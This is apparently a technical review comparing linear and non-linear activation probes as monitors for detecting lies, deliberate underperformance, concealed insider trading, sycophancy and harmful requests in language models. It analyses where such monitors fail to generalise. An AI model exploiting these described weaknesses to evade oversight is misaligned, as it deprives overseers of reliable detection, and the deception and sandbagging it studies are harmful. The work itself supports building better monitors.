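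On long transcripts, what matters is how the cost grows and how much the monitor has to remember. A maximum needs only the highest score so far, and a rolling mean needs the last ten scores as well. An attention probe might seem to need all earlier tokens, since every new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues show that it does not. For each head, the monitor stores the current average A and the total Z of the exponentials exp(q·h). When a token with value x arrives, it adds the token's exponential e to Z and updates the average:

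A ← A + (e/Z)(x − A)

For example, if A is 0.2, Z is 50 and the new token has e = 50 and x = 5, then Z becomes 100 and A becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.6. The monitor can then discard the token's activation. Total computation grows in proportion to the transcript's length, and memory stays constant. In practice, the monitor stores the logarithm of Z to avoid overflow. The method fails for probes with several layers of attention, such as the axial probe, which must keep information about every earlier token in their window.

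Training a monitor on long transcripts takes more resources than running it on them. One layer's activations for a one-million-token prompt take up about 10.8 gigabytes, at 5,376 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues found that adding long prompts to the training data multiplied the resources needed for training by 22, mainly because the activations no longer fitted into their chips' memory. They therefore wanted a pooling rule that works on long transcripts after training on short ones.

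A black-box monitor has to process the whole text with a second language model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth as much compute. They also combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system allows requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. In their main example, 8% of requests go to the language model. If those requests are of average length, the whole system uses about 8% as much compute as running the language model on every request, and the choice of probe hardly affects the total.

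## What theory says a linear probe can and cannot detect

A linear probe can detect a property only if some direction in the model's activations tracks it. How much a non-linear monitor can improve on a linear probe therefore depends on how language models store information. Many researchers assume that models store it along directions (the linear representation hypothesis).

### The linear representation hypothesis

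A feature is any property of a text that a model might keep track of, such as whether the text is a question or mentions dogs. Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction d, and the activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two good reasons to expect something like this. Much of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which picks out directions easily, and researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal. But the paper calls the strongest version, in which every feature is a clean and universal direction, "almost certainly false".

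*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak form, that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the feature that failed the test was not one of the linear ones. The designer of a monitor cannot learn from either form whether lying is a linear feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also point out that the main theorems predicting linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, while probes usually work best in the middle layers.

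A linear probe can also fail on a feature that has its own direction. If a model stores more features than an activation has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so other features also affect the probe's score. Suppose deception adds 1 to the score, and each of 30 unrelated features in the same text adds 0.05. Together, the unrelated features add 1.5, which is more than deception adds.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares how many dimensions an activation needs for weighted sums or non-linear methods to recover its features. If at most k of m features are active at once, a suitable non-linear method can recover all of them from an activation whose number of dimensions grows like k·log(m/k). Weighted sums need a number of dimensions that grows at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k). With 100 active features, that is about 22 times as many,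 ignoring constant factors.

The theorem gives only limited support for non-linear monitors, because it concerns recovering every feature in every possible combination, whereas a monitor needs to detect only one feature in typical text. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and an activation function to each linear probe hardly changes the requirement. The non-linear method in their comparison searches for the smallest set of feature strengths that would reproduce the whole activation, which a small MLP probe is not designed to do.

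### A lie as a combination of belief and assertion

Linear probes face a more serious difficulty when the property to be detected is a relation between two features. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Let b be 1 if the model believes the correct answer is yes and −1 if it believes the correct answer is no. Let a be 1 if it answers yes and −1 if it answers no. The model lies when a and b differ, that is, when ab = −1.

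Suppose the activation holds belief and assertion on two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, so that h = bu + av. Every linear probe then has the score s = βb + αa + c, where β = w·u, α = w·v and c is the probe's constant. There are four cases:

| Belief b | Assertion a | Lie? | Linear score | −ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | c + (β + α) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | c − (β + α) | −1 |
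| 1 | −1 | Yes | c + (β − α) | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | c − (β − α) | 1 |

The two honest scores are at equal distances above and below c, and so are the two scores for lies. Whichever pair is further from c has one score above both scores in the other pair and one below both. When the four cases are equally common, a random lie therefore scores above a random honest answer exactly half the time. If the distances are equal, counting ties as half gives the same result. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every choice of weights. The score −ab is 1 for both lies and −1 for both honest answers, so its AUROC is 1.0. A monitor can compute it as −(u·h)(v·h), which needs only one product of two weighted sums.

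In this example, the linear probe can catch half of all lies with no false positives, even though its AUROC is 0.5. With the score b − a, a model that denies something it believes scores 2, both kinds of honest answer score 0, and a model that affirms something it disbelieves scores −2. A threshold of 1 therefore catches only the first kind of lie. The second kind scores below the honest answers, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags every honest answer.

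The result also depends on the four cases being equally common. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, and the model lies half the time whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". The score −a then has an AUROC of 0.90, although it only detects the word "no". A probe can therefore look like a good lie detector on an unbalanced test set when it has no information about the relation between belief and assertion.

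### When the model computes the product itself

Now suppose that a layer of the model has multiplied belief by assertion and added the result along a third direction t:

h = bu + av + (ab)t

A linear probe with weights −t outputs exactly −ab and has an AUROC of 1.0. The dispute over linear and non-linear monitors is therefore largely about what models compute. A linear probe is enough if the model has already multiplied a and b; otherwise the monitor has to multiply them.

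A model that lies on purpose might start with an intention i, equal to 1 for honesty and −1 for deception, and use its belief b to work out its assertion, a = ib. Since b is either 1 or −1, multiplying both sides by b gives ab = i. The intention is therefore the product that the probe needs, and the model has it before it answers, without having to multiply belief by assertion. But a model that learned to give false answers through training might go straight from the question to the false answer without representing any such intention.

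Some evidence suggests that models compute products even when they have no obvious use for them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 forum post, tested LLaMA-2-13B on statements that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", some of which contained the word "not". The XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds, so a lie is the XOR of "believes yes" and "says yes". A linear probe could read the XOR of the name and the negation almost perfectly. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still read each property separately but not their XOR, which suggests that the trained model computes it.

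A commenter on the post adds that truth has the same form in the contrast-pair method of Burns and colleagues, which attaches both possible answers to each question. The completed text is true if the attached answer matches the correct one. Linear methods had some success there too.

Having the product available creates a new problem, however. Suppose yes is the right answer to every training question, so b is always 1. Then −a and −ab are identical on the training data. A probe that weights them equally scores −a − ab = −a(1 + b), which is 0 whenever b = −1. The probe detects lies perfectly in training but is no better than guessing when the right answer is no.

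In practice the weights need not be equal. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear read-out can recover both a simple feature and an XOR, but the XOR requires weights of up to 13.3 in size, compared with 4 for the simple feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the simple feature. *Compressed Computation* offers this as a reason why probes often generalise despite XORs. For lie detection, though, the simple feature is the wrong one. A probe trained only on questions whose answer is yes would tend to learn "the model said no" instead of "the model lied". Including all four combinations of belief and assertion in the training data fixes this, because neither then predicts the label by itself.

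### OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is the best-known case in which researchers thought a model had a non-linear representation and then found a linear one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on sequences of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

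Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, while an MLP probe with one hidden layer got it down to 1.7%. They also used the MLP probe to edit the activations so that one square changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. This looked like good evidence that the model used a non-linear representation of the board.

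In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for these relative labels reached 99.6% accuracy. For colour labels, a linear probe reached at most 75.0% and an MLP probe reached 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for the relative labels worked even on a single-layer version of the model.

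Disc colour is a product of two features, as in the belief and assertion example. Let m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let r = 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when mr = 1 and white when mr = −1. The model has directions for m, but getting colour requires multiplying m by r. Nanda speculates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the MLP probe extracted both features and computed their XOR. Consistent with this, a linear probe for colour was nearly perfect when he trained and tested it only on moves by one player, which fixes r.

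Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the linear directions. They shifted the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square and compared the model's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the more complicated edit based on the MLP probe.

For researchers who want to understand models, the OthelloGPT episode supports looking harder for a linear representation before accepting a non-linear one. It supports linear monitors less clearly, because someone who needed to know the colours and had not thought of "mine or yours" would have done far better with the MLP. The people who label a deception dataset may likewise use a distinction that the model does not. OthelloGPT is also a tiny model with a fully specified world, so the result shows that such a mismatch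 can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is in large language models.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features take more than one direction to describe. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the main source for circular features, shows that in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B the activations for the days of the week and for the months each lie around a circle.

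When a model represents a concept as a circle, a linear probe can still detect many labels, depending on how each label divides the circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A probe that points towards Wednesday scores 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. A linear probe can also separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the others. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four, because no straight line has only those three on one side.

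Linear probes are less suited to other shapes. Lee and colleagues list an older type of network that encodes a token's position by its distance from a centre. Opposite directions then mean the same thing, and a linear probe's weighted sum cannot measure the distance. They also report that several language models arrange numbers in a spiral. Oldfield and colleagues cite exceptions of this kind as a reason for building polynomial classifiers, which they apply to harmful requests, a misuse problem. None of these shapes represents lying, and the measured geometry of deception is a separate matter.

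Truth is closer to the subject. Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal*, found that the difference between true and false statements involves two directions. With τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the part of the activation that depends on truth is roughly

τg + τp·q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell these apart, because p is always 1, so it uses both. On negated statements the contribution from q changes sign and works against the contribution from g. This accounts for the failure of the early truth classifiers on negations. The solution was still linear, since a probe trained on both kinds of statement can rely on g and ignore q.

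Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar for deception. They trained linear probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on prompted behaviours that resemble misalignment. The AUROC was 0.87 for a model that denied insider trading when asked, 0.71 for a model that concealed it in a report, and 0.61 for deliberate underperformance. Linear probes trained on data from each target setting scored 0.95, 0.94 and 0.87. As in Natarajan and colleagues' tests, a good linear boundary existed but the probe had not learned it from the original training data, so poor transfer is weak evidence that a feature is non-linear.

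### Why fitting the training data proves little

A linear probe that separates its training examples perfectly may have found nothing at all. For d + 1 activations with d numbers each, the probe has d weights and one constant, which makes d + 1 adjustable values. Requiring a score of 1 for every bad example and −1 for every good one gives d + 1 equations:

w·hⱼ + c = yⱼ

If d + 1 activations in d dimensions are in general position, exactly one linear function with a bias term fits their labels exactly, whatever the labels are. Three points in two dimensions are in general position if they do not lie on one line, and a straight line can then separate any one of them from the other two. The same is true of 4,097 transcripts in 4,096 dimensions, with each transcript represented by one activation. A researcher with 1,000 such transcripts could assign the labels by coin toss and still find a linear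 probe that matches every label.

This is consistent with the belief and assertion example, where no linear probe could separate the four cases, because those four activations lie in a single plane and so are not in general position. Real transcripts also differ in topic, length, wording and many other ways, which pushes their activations out of that plane. A linear probe can then use these incidental differences to separate the lies in its training set, even if the model never computed the product of belief and assertion. The probe will fail on new transcripts because their incidental details are different.

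Perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a deception direction when the dataset has few examples relative to the number of activation dimensions. It isn't evidence of a non-linear representation of deception either, since an MLP can fit the same examples at least as easily.

### Whether the model or the probe does the work

The oldest objection to non-linear probes is that they may compute the property themselves. Nanda describes the extreme case for OthelloGPT, in which a probe as powerful as the model reads the moves from the activations and works out the board itself. The probe's high accuracy would show only that the activations contain the moves.

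According to Yoo and Skapars, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a probe's high accuracy alone cannot show that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task itself or used surface cues. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. In a control task for words, every word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

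A control task for deception could give each topic a random label, train the probe on some transcripts about every topic and test it on others about the same topics. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on real deception labels and 60% on the random ones, while an MLP scores 92% and 88%. The MLP is slightly more accurate but far less selective, because it can memorise the topics' random labels almost as well as it detects deception. Its 92% is therefore more suspect, particularly if deceptive and honest transcripts tend to be about different topics.

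Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did for OthelloGPT. On the random network, the MLP probe's error rate was between 25.4% and 26.4%, not much better than the linear probe's 26.7% to 28.9%. An MLP of that size could not compute the board from the information about the moves that a random network preserves. The MLP probe's 1.7% error rate on the trained model therefore depended on computation that the model had done, even if the probe did the final multiplication.

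A defender of monitors can reply that it need not matter whether the model or the probe does the computation. Hewitt and Liang ask what a model represents, whereas a monitor's job is to flag bad behaviour. If the model's activations encode what it believes and what it asserts, and an MLP multiplies the two, the MLP has detected the lie. That is enough for monitoring, provided that the MLP also works on lies from new models, new topics and new kinds of deception.

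A monitor should generalise, but this is hard to establish in advance, and whether the model or the probe does the computation affects how likely it is. Lee and colleagues distinguish between showing that a feature can be read from an activation and showing that the model uses it to produce its output. Probing can establish only the first. A feature that the model uses is hard to remove without changing the model's behaviour, whereas a readable by-product could disappear after a little more training while the model kept lying. A monitor that works out suspicious topics or phrases for itself is weaker still, because a language model reading the transcript could do the same. Linear probes can also rely on by-products and topics, but a more expressive probe has more ways to do so.

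### The price of extra capacity

The separability argument also applies to a quadratic classifier, because such a classifier is a linear probe on a longer list, which contains the original activation values and every product of two of them. For 4,096 values, the list has about 8.4 million entries, so an unrestricted quadratic classifier could fit arbitrary labels on about 8.4 million examples in general position, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe.

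Deception datasets are much smaller than that, so some products will match the labels by luck. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and all the candidate features are independent of the labels. Among 4,096 such features, the strongest correlation with the labels will typically be about 0.12. Among 8.4 million, it will be about 0.17. A genuine signal with a correlation of 0.15 would therefore usually stand out among the 4,096 features but not among the 8.4 million. An MLP faces the same difficulty even though it does not list its products in this way, because it can form many combinations that fit the training labels, and only a few of them will hold on other data.

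Designers can limit how freely a quadratic classifier fits its training data. Oldfield and colleagues restrict their quadratic term to a small number of learned directions, and most training methods penalise large weights or stop early. These limits help only if the classifier can still learn the useful combinations. In the belief and assertion example, a single product is enough, so even a severely restricted quadratic classifier could succeed where every linear probe fails. If the model has already computed that product, the quadratic classifier has no advantage over a linear probe and has some extra risk of fitting noise.

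Results from Yoo and Skapars suggest that even linear probes can have too much freedom. They restricted their role-play probe to between 8 and 15 principal components on average, the main directions in which the training activations vary. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for concealed insider trading and from 0.61 to 0.83 for deliberate underperformance. They had chosen those components using labelled examples from the target settings, so the figures show what was possible and are not a fair estimate of performance on unseen deception. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions of the training data alone, the AUROC still rose to 0.88 for concealed trading, but only to 0.66 for underperformance.

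## Controlled comparisons on labelled prompts and instructed lies

The simplest way to check whether a more flexible probe is worth the extra risk of fitting noise is to train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same labelled transcripts and test both on new ones. Researchers have done this mostly with harmful requests and less often with lies. In most of the lie datasets, the model lied because it was instructed to or was given a role that required it, so a good score is weak evidence that a probe would detect a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

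### Harmful requests

Oldfield and colleagues tested their polynomial classifier on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with about 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The probe reads the user's prompt, so the task tests whether it can detect misuse, not whether it can detect dishonesty by the model.

They took activations from two layers in each of four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. They report F1, which combines recall R with precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives F1 on the test set as a percentage, averaged over five training runs, for the layer that did best on validation data. The MLP has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

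| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial (degree 5) | Polynomial minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, but by at most 1.35 points. It beat the MLP by 0.09 to 0.71 points and lost to the simpler bilinear probe on Llama. On Qwen3, the MLP and the bilinear probe did slightly worse than the linear probe.

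Some of the polynomial's remaining advantage comes from the choice of layer. In a separate sweep over six layers of Llama 3.2 3B, both the linear probe and the polynomial did best on validation data at layer 12, where their test scores were 84.62 and 84.78, a difference of 0.16 points. The table uses layer 16, where the linear probe scored 1.4 points lower and the polynomial 0.3 points lower. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the layer in the same way gives a difference of 0.39 points. A polynomial classifier may therefore partly make up for a poorly chosen layer, but a designer who can test several layers gets most of the same benefit from a linear probe.

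In their introduction, Oldfield and colleagues claim accuracy improvements of "up to 10%" over linear probes. This figure comes from Gemma 3 27B at layer 40 and applies to two categories of harmful prompt, those about individuals' private information and those about social stereotypes and discrimination. Over the whole test set at that layer, F1 rose from 86.86 with the linear probe to 88.50 with the non-linear monitor, and the linear probe alone reached 88.03 at layer 32. Splitting 1,700 test prompts into many categories leaves few in each, so the largest difference is probably partly due to chance. Operators of a service for which one of those two categories is especially important would have reason to repeat the test with more prompts.

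Changing the evaluation data affected F1 much more than changing the probe. On validation prompts drawn at random from the training collection, the linear probe's F1 was between 95.1 and 97.8 and the polynomial's between 97.2 and 98.3. On the separate test set, both fell by 9 to 13 points. On Qwen3, the polynomial's lead shrank from 1.85 points on the validation prompts to 0.04 on the test set.

One result is more favourable to non-linear monitors. Oldfield and colleagues applied the probes trained on WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The polynomial caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe, and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones instead of 12.5%. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not match both rates, because lowering its false alarms would also lower its recall. F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe,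 53.0 for a large MLP and 57.7 for the polynomial. On a set of texts from OpenAI's moderation work, the polynomial again had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the linear probe, but its F1 was only 2.8 points higher.

These tests cover a single model at layer 40, which was not the linear probe's better layer. The datasets also use different definitions of harm. ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as acceptable, but both the polynomial and the MLP flagged it. The ToxicChat result therefore doesn't yet establish that polynomials generalise better, though it justifies more cross-dataset comparisons with the layer tuned for each probe.

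A polynomial restricted to a single learned direction per degree could not reliably beat the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least 32. Detecting harmful prompts therefore does not seem to depend on a single product, like the product of belief and assertion in a lie. Oldfield and colleagues also expect small datasets to need stronger measures against overfitting, which matters for lie detection, where researchers often train probes on about a thousand examples or fewer.

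### Pooling in high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of combining tokens. It defines an interaction as high-stakes if the text suggests that what the model says or does could have serious consequences, as when a user asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. A company might want to examine such conversations more closely. High stakes don't imply misuse or misalignment, though, since the user may mean well and the model may answer honestly.

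GPT-4o wrote the training prompts. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a simple classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". They then trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, which included real conversations and medical texts. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets.

McKenzie and colleagues tried six pooling rules. One was mean pooling, which keeps the monitor linear. The others included the maximum, the maximum of rolling means, the attention probe and a "softmax" rule that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, which they explain by the fact that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Attention came first on the development data, with a mean AUROC above 0.95, while softmax scored slightly higher than attention on the test data. Both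 improved only slightly on mean pooling.

Mean pooling was best with few training examples, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more, as one would expect if learned or non-linear pooling helps but needs more data to fit. Adding labelled examples from the target datasets helped much more than any pooling rule. Just 32 of them improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B used as a black-box monitor. Without them, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

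In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, training the probes on 3,000 of the same synthetic prompts. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and the mean-pooled linear probe 0.993. Both did worse on 2,984 real conversations from Anthropic, where the linear probe scored 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio had picked the layer using a mean-pooled probe, which may have slightly favoured the linear one, so the result is better evidence that the two probes perform similarly than that mean pooling is superior.

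McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the same conversations with the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to model size. But the scores they quote from McKenzie and colleagues rise only from 0.887 at 8B to 0.916 at 70B, so differences in training and data preparation probably contributed too.

The probes ranked differently on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In this dataset, a supposed professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either repeats the error or corrects it. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word. Probes that use only the last token scored highest, at 0.976 on familiar topics and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was absent from training. The mean-pooled probes scored lowest because averaging diluted the one informative word. The attention probe scored nearly as well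 as the last-token probes, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word.

Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes on instructed deception. In the role-play scenarios, the evidence is in what the model says rather than in its system prompt. The mean-pooled linear probe was the best of their five designs on these scenarios, but it scored only 0.706.

In practice, attention is therefore useful because it avoids a large drop in performance when the designer does not know where in a transcript the evidence will be. If the designer does know, a fixed rule does as well or better. None of these experiments used very long transcripts, which Kramár and colleagues designed their pooling rules for Gemini to handle.

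### A test with no room for improvement

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar compared linear and MLP probes on instructed lies. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give false answers. The probes read the activation on the last token of each reply. The MLP had 256 hidden units.

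| Gemma 3 model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.999 |

These AUROCs come from 200 honest and 200 deceptive test replies, which form 40,000 pairs, so a difference of 0.001 corresponds to about 40 pairs. A linear probe already scores 0.998 or above, which leaves no room for another monitor to do measurably better. The comparison therefore cannot show whether non-linearity helps.

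The task was also easier than lie detection. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive were correct answers, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The linear probe separated these from honest replies just as well as it separated the real lies, which suggests that it was detecting the effect of the instruction. The result therefore provides very little evidence about how linearly a model represents lying itself.

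The informative comparison would have been on the study's harder tests, where linear probes failed badly. Kumar ran those tests with linear probes.

### Whether deception has a single direction

The evidence does not support Kumar's conclusion that the data "decisively" reject the hypothesis of a single deception direction. If correct, the conclusion would be a strong argument for monitors that do more than compute one weighted sum.

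The main argument uses principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. A probe restricted to the first component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model. With five components the range was 0.908 to 0.990, and with 50 it was 0.994 to 0.999. Kumar infers that the signal needs several dimensions.

However, principal component analysis ignores the labels. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the topic, is unrelated to lying, and has a standard deviation of 10. The second is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest reply. The first principal component is the topic, so its AUROC is 0.5, but the single direction (0, 1) separates lies from honest replies perfectly. The failure of the first component therefore shows only that deception is not the largest source of variation.

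Logistic regression on 50 components also uses a single direction, because it gives each component a weight, and the weighted sum of 50 directions is another direction in the original activation space. The linear probe that scored at least 0.998 on every model uses only the projection of each activation onto one vector, w, so Kumar's own results show that one direction is enough on this dataset.

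Kumar also tested whether any component of the differences between deceptive and honest activations stands out from chance. To simulate chance, Kumar reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences 1,000 times. No component stood out in any dataset, and Kumar takes this to mean that deception forms no coherent subspace.

But if the procedure reverses whole difference vectors, as its description suggests, it could hardly give any other result. Principal components depend on the average of the products ddᵀ, where d is one difference, usually after subtracting the mean difference. Reversing d leaves ddᵀ unchanged. If lying shifts every activation in the same direction, subtracting the mean removes that shift from the real data. In the simulated data, the reversals have already cancelled the mean, so subtracting it leaves the shift in place, which makes the largest component bigger. The largest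 component of the real data can then match the simulated ones but not clearly exceed them. The ratios Kumar reports, all between 0.798 and 1.000, fit this explanation.

Yoo and Skapars measured the geometry better. They expressed activations from Llama 3.1 8B in terms of 100 principal components of the role-play training data. Their restricted probes used only some of these components, chosen with labelled target examples. As a control, they kept the same number of components but chose those with the most variance. The control worked as well on the easiest target, a model denying insider trading, but far worse on concealed trading and deliberate underperformance. On these harder targets, the useful directions for detecting deception were therefore not the ones with the most variance, which is another reason to distrust the first-component test.

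Choosing components by their importance to the original role-play probe did not help either, since these probes transferred about as badly as the full one. Choosing those that mattered most to a probe trained on the *target* data even gave an AUROC below 0.5 for underperformance. In each case, the final probe still learned its weights from the role-play data. A component may separate deceptive from honest replies in both datasets but in opposite directions, in which case weights learned on one would be wrong for the other.

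All of Yoo and Skapars' probes were linear, so their results do not show whether a curved boundary would transfer better.

### Transfer between kinds of lie

Kumar's strongest evidence against a *universal* direction is that probes failed to transfer between kinds of lie. Besides factual lies, the study used role-play deception and the MASK dataset, in which a model's answer contradicts a belief it expressed elsewhere. Every linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of lie it was trained on. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B were as follows:

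| Trained on | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Four of the six transfer scores were below chance. Probes on the smaller models also transferred poorly on average, although some pairs of training and test sets gave high scores. On the 4B model, for example, the role-play probe scored 0.87 on factual lies and 0.85 on MASK.

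Kumar tested whether the choice of layer explained the poor transfer by retraining each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset. On average, this did not help. However, the averages in that analysis are hard to reconcile with the table above. The analysis gives a baseline of 0.602 for the 27B model, but the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418.

Even if the table's results are accurate, they show only that the learned directions differ. Each probe had 1,200 training examples, while activations in the three larger models contain between 2,560 and 5,376 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, many directions fit the training data perfectly, and training on one kind of lie does not favour a direction that also works for the other two. A more direct test would train one linear probe on all three datasets together and measure it on new examples of each. If that probe succeeded,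 it would show that a shared direction exists and that separate training missed it. If it failed while an MLP succeeded, that would be evidence for a non-linear monitor.

Kumar's experiment with writing styles supports this emphasis on training data. Kumar tested the linear probes trained on factual lies on models that also had to answer like a pirate, in slang, sarcastically or in one of five other styles. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new linear probes on the other four styles, where the mean AUROC was 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model.

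The added styles contributed less to the recovery than those figures suggest, at least for the 27B model. Between the two experiments, Kumar also changed the layer from 27 to 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four held-out styles, and the extra data raised this to 0.983. Most of the improvement from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer. The probe was linear in both experiments, so its near-total failure at layer 27 did not show that detection required a non-linear monitor.

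*Beyond Liars' Bench* directly compares a linear and a polynomial probe on unfamiliar lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained the probes on existing honesty data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a benchmark built from the replies of open models. In one, the model follows an instruction to convince a user of something false, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to keep a user's gender secret denies knowing it. In the other two, the model is not instructed to lie, but responds to a harmful request either by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong or by denying knowledge it has.

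The average AUROCs in the table cover two layers of Mistral Small 3.1 24B and one layer of Gemma 2 27B, which is read both directly and through a sparse autoencoder.

| Probe | Activations | Training data | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reply | Other lies | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Polynomial (degree 2) | Reply | Other lies | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | Follow-up answer | Other lies | 0.41 | 0.50 |
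| Logistic regression | Follow-up answer | Same dataset as the test | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The polynomial did worse than logistic regression on Mistral and better on Gemma 2. Neither difference is strong evidence for either probe, since all four scores are close to 0.5 and the study includes no significance tests. The probes also shared the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so a separately tuned polynomial might have done better.

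The 0.93 is more revealing, but comparing it with the 0.47 or 0.42 is not quite fair, because the probe that scored 0.93 read different activations, those on the answer to a follow-up question. The third row of the table is the proper comparison, since it uses the same kind of linear probe on the same activations and differs only in the training data. Training on half of each test dataset instead of on other lies raised the average from 0.41 to 0.93 on Mistral and from 0.50 to 0.77 on Gemma 2.

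A lack of expressivity therefore cannot explain the failure on Mistral, since a linear function of those activations was enough. The original training data did not contain enough information to identify that function, and training a polynomial on the same data does not add any. If two features always occur together in the training lies but not in the test lies, even a more flexible probe cannot learn from the training data which one matters.

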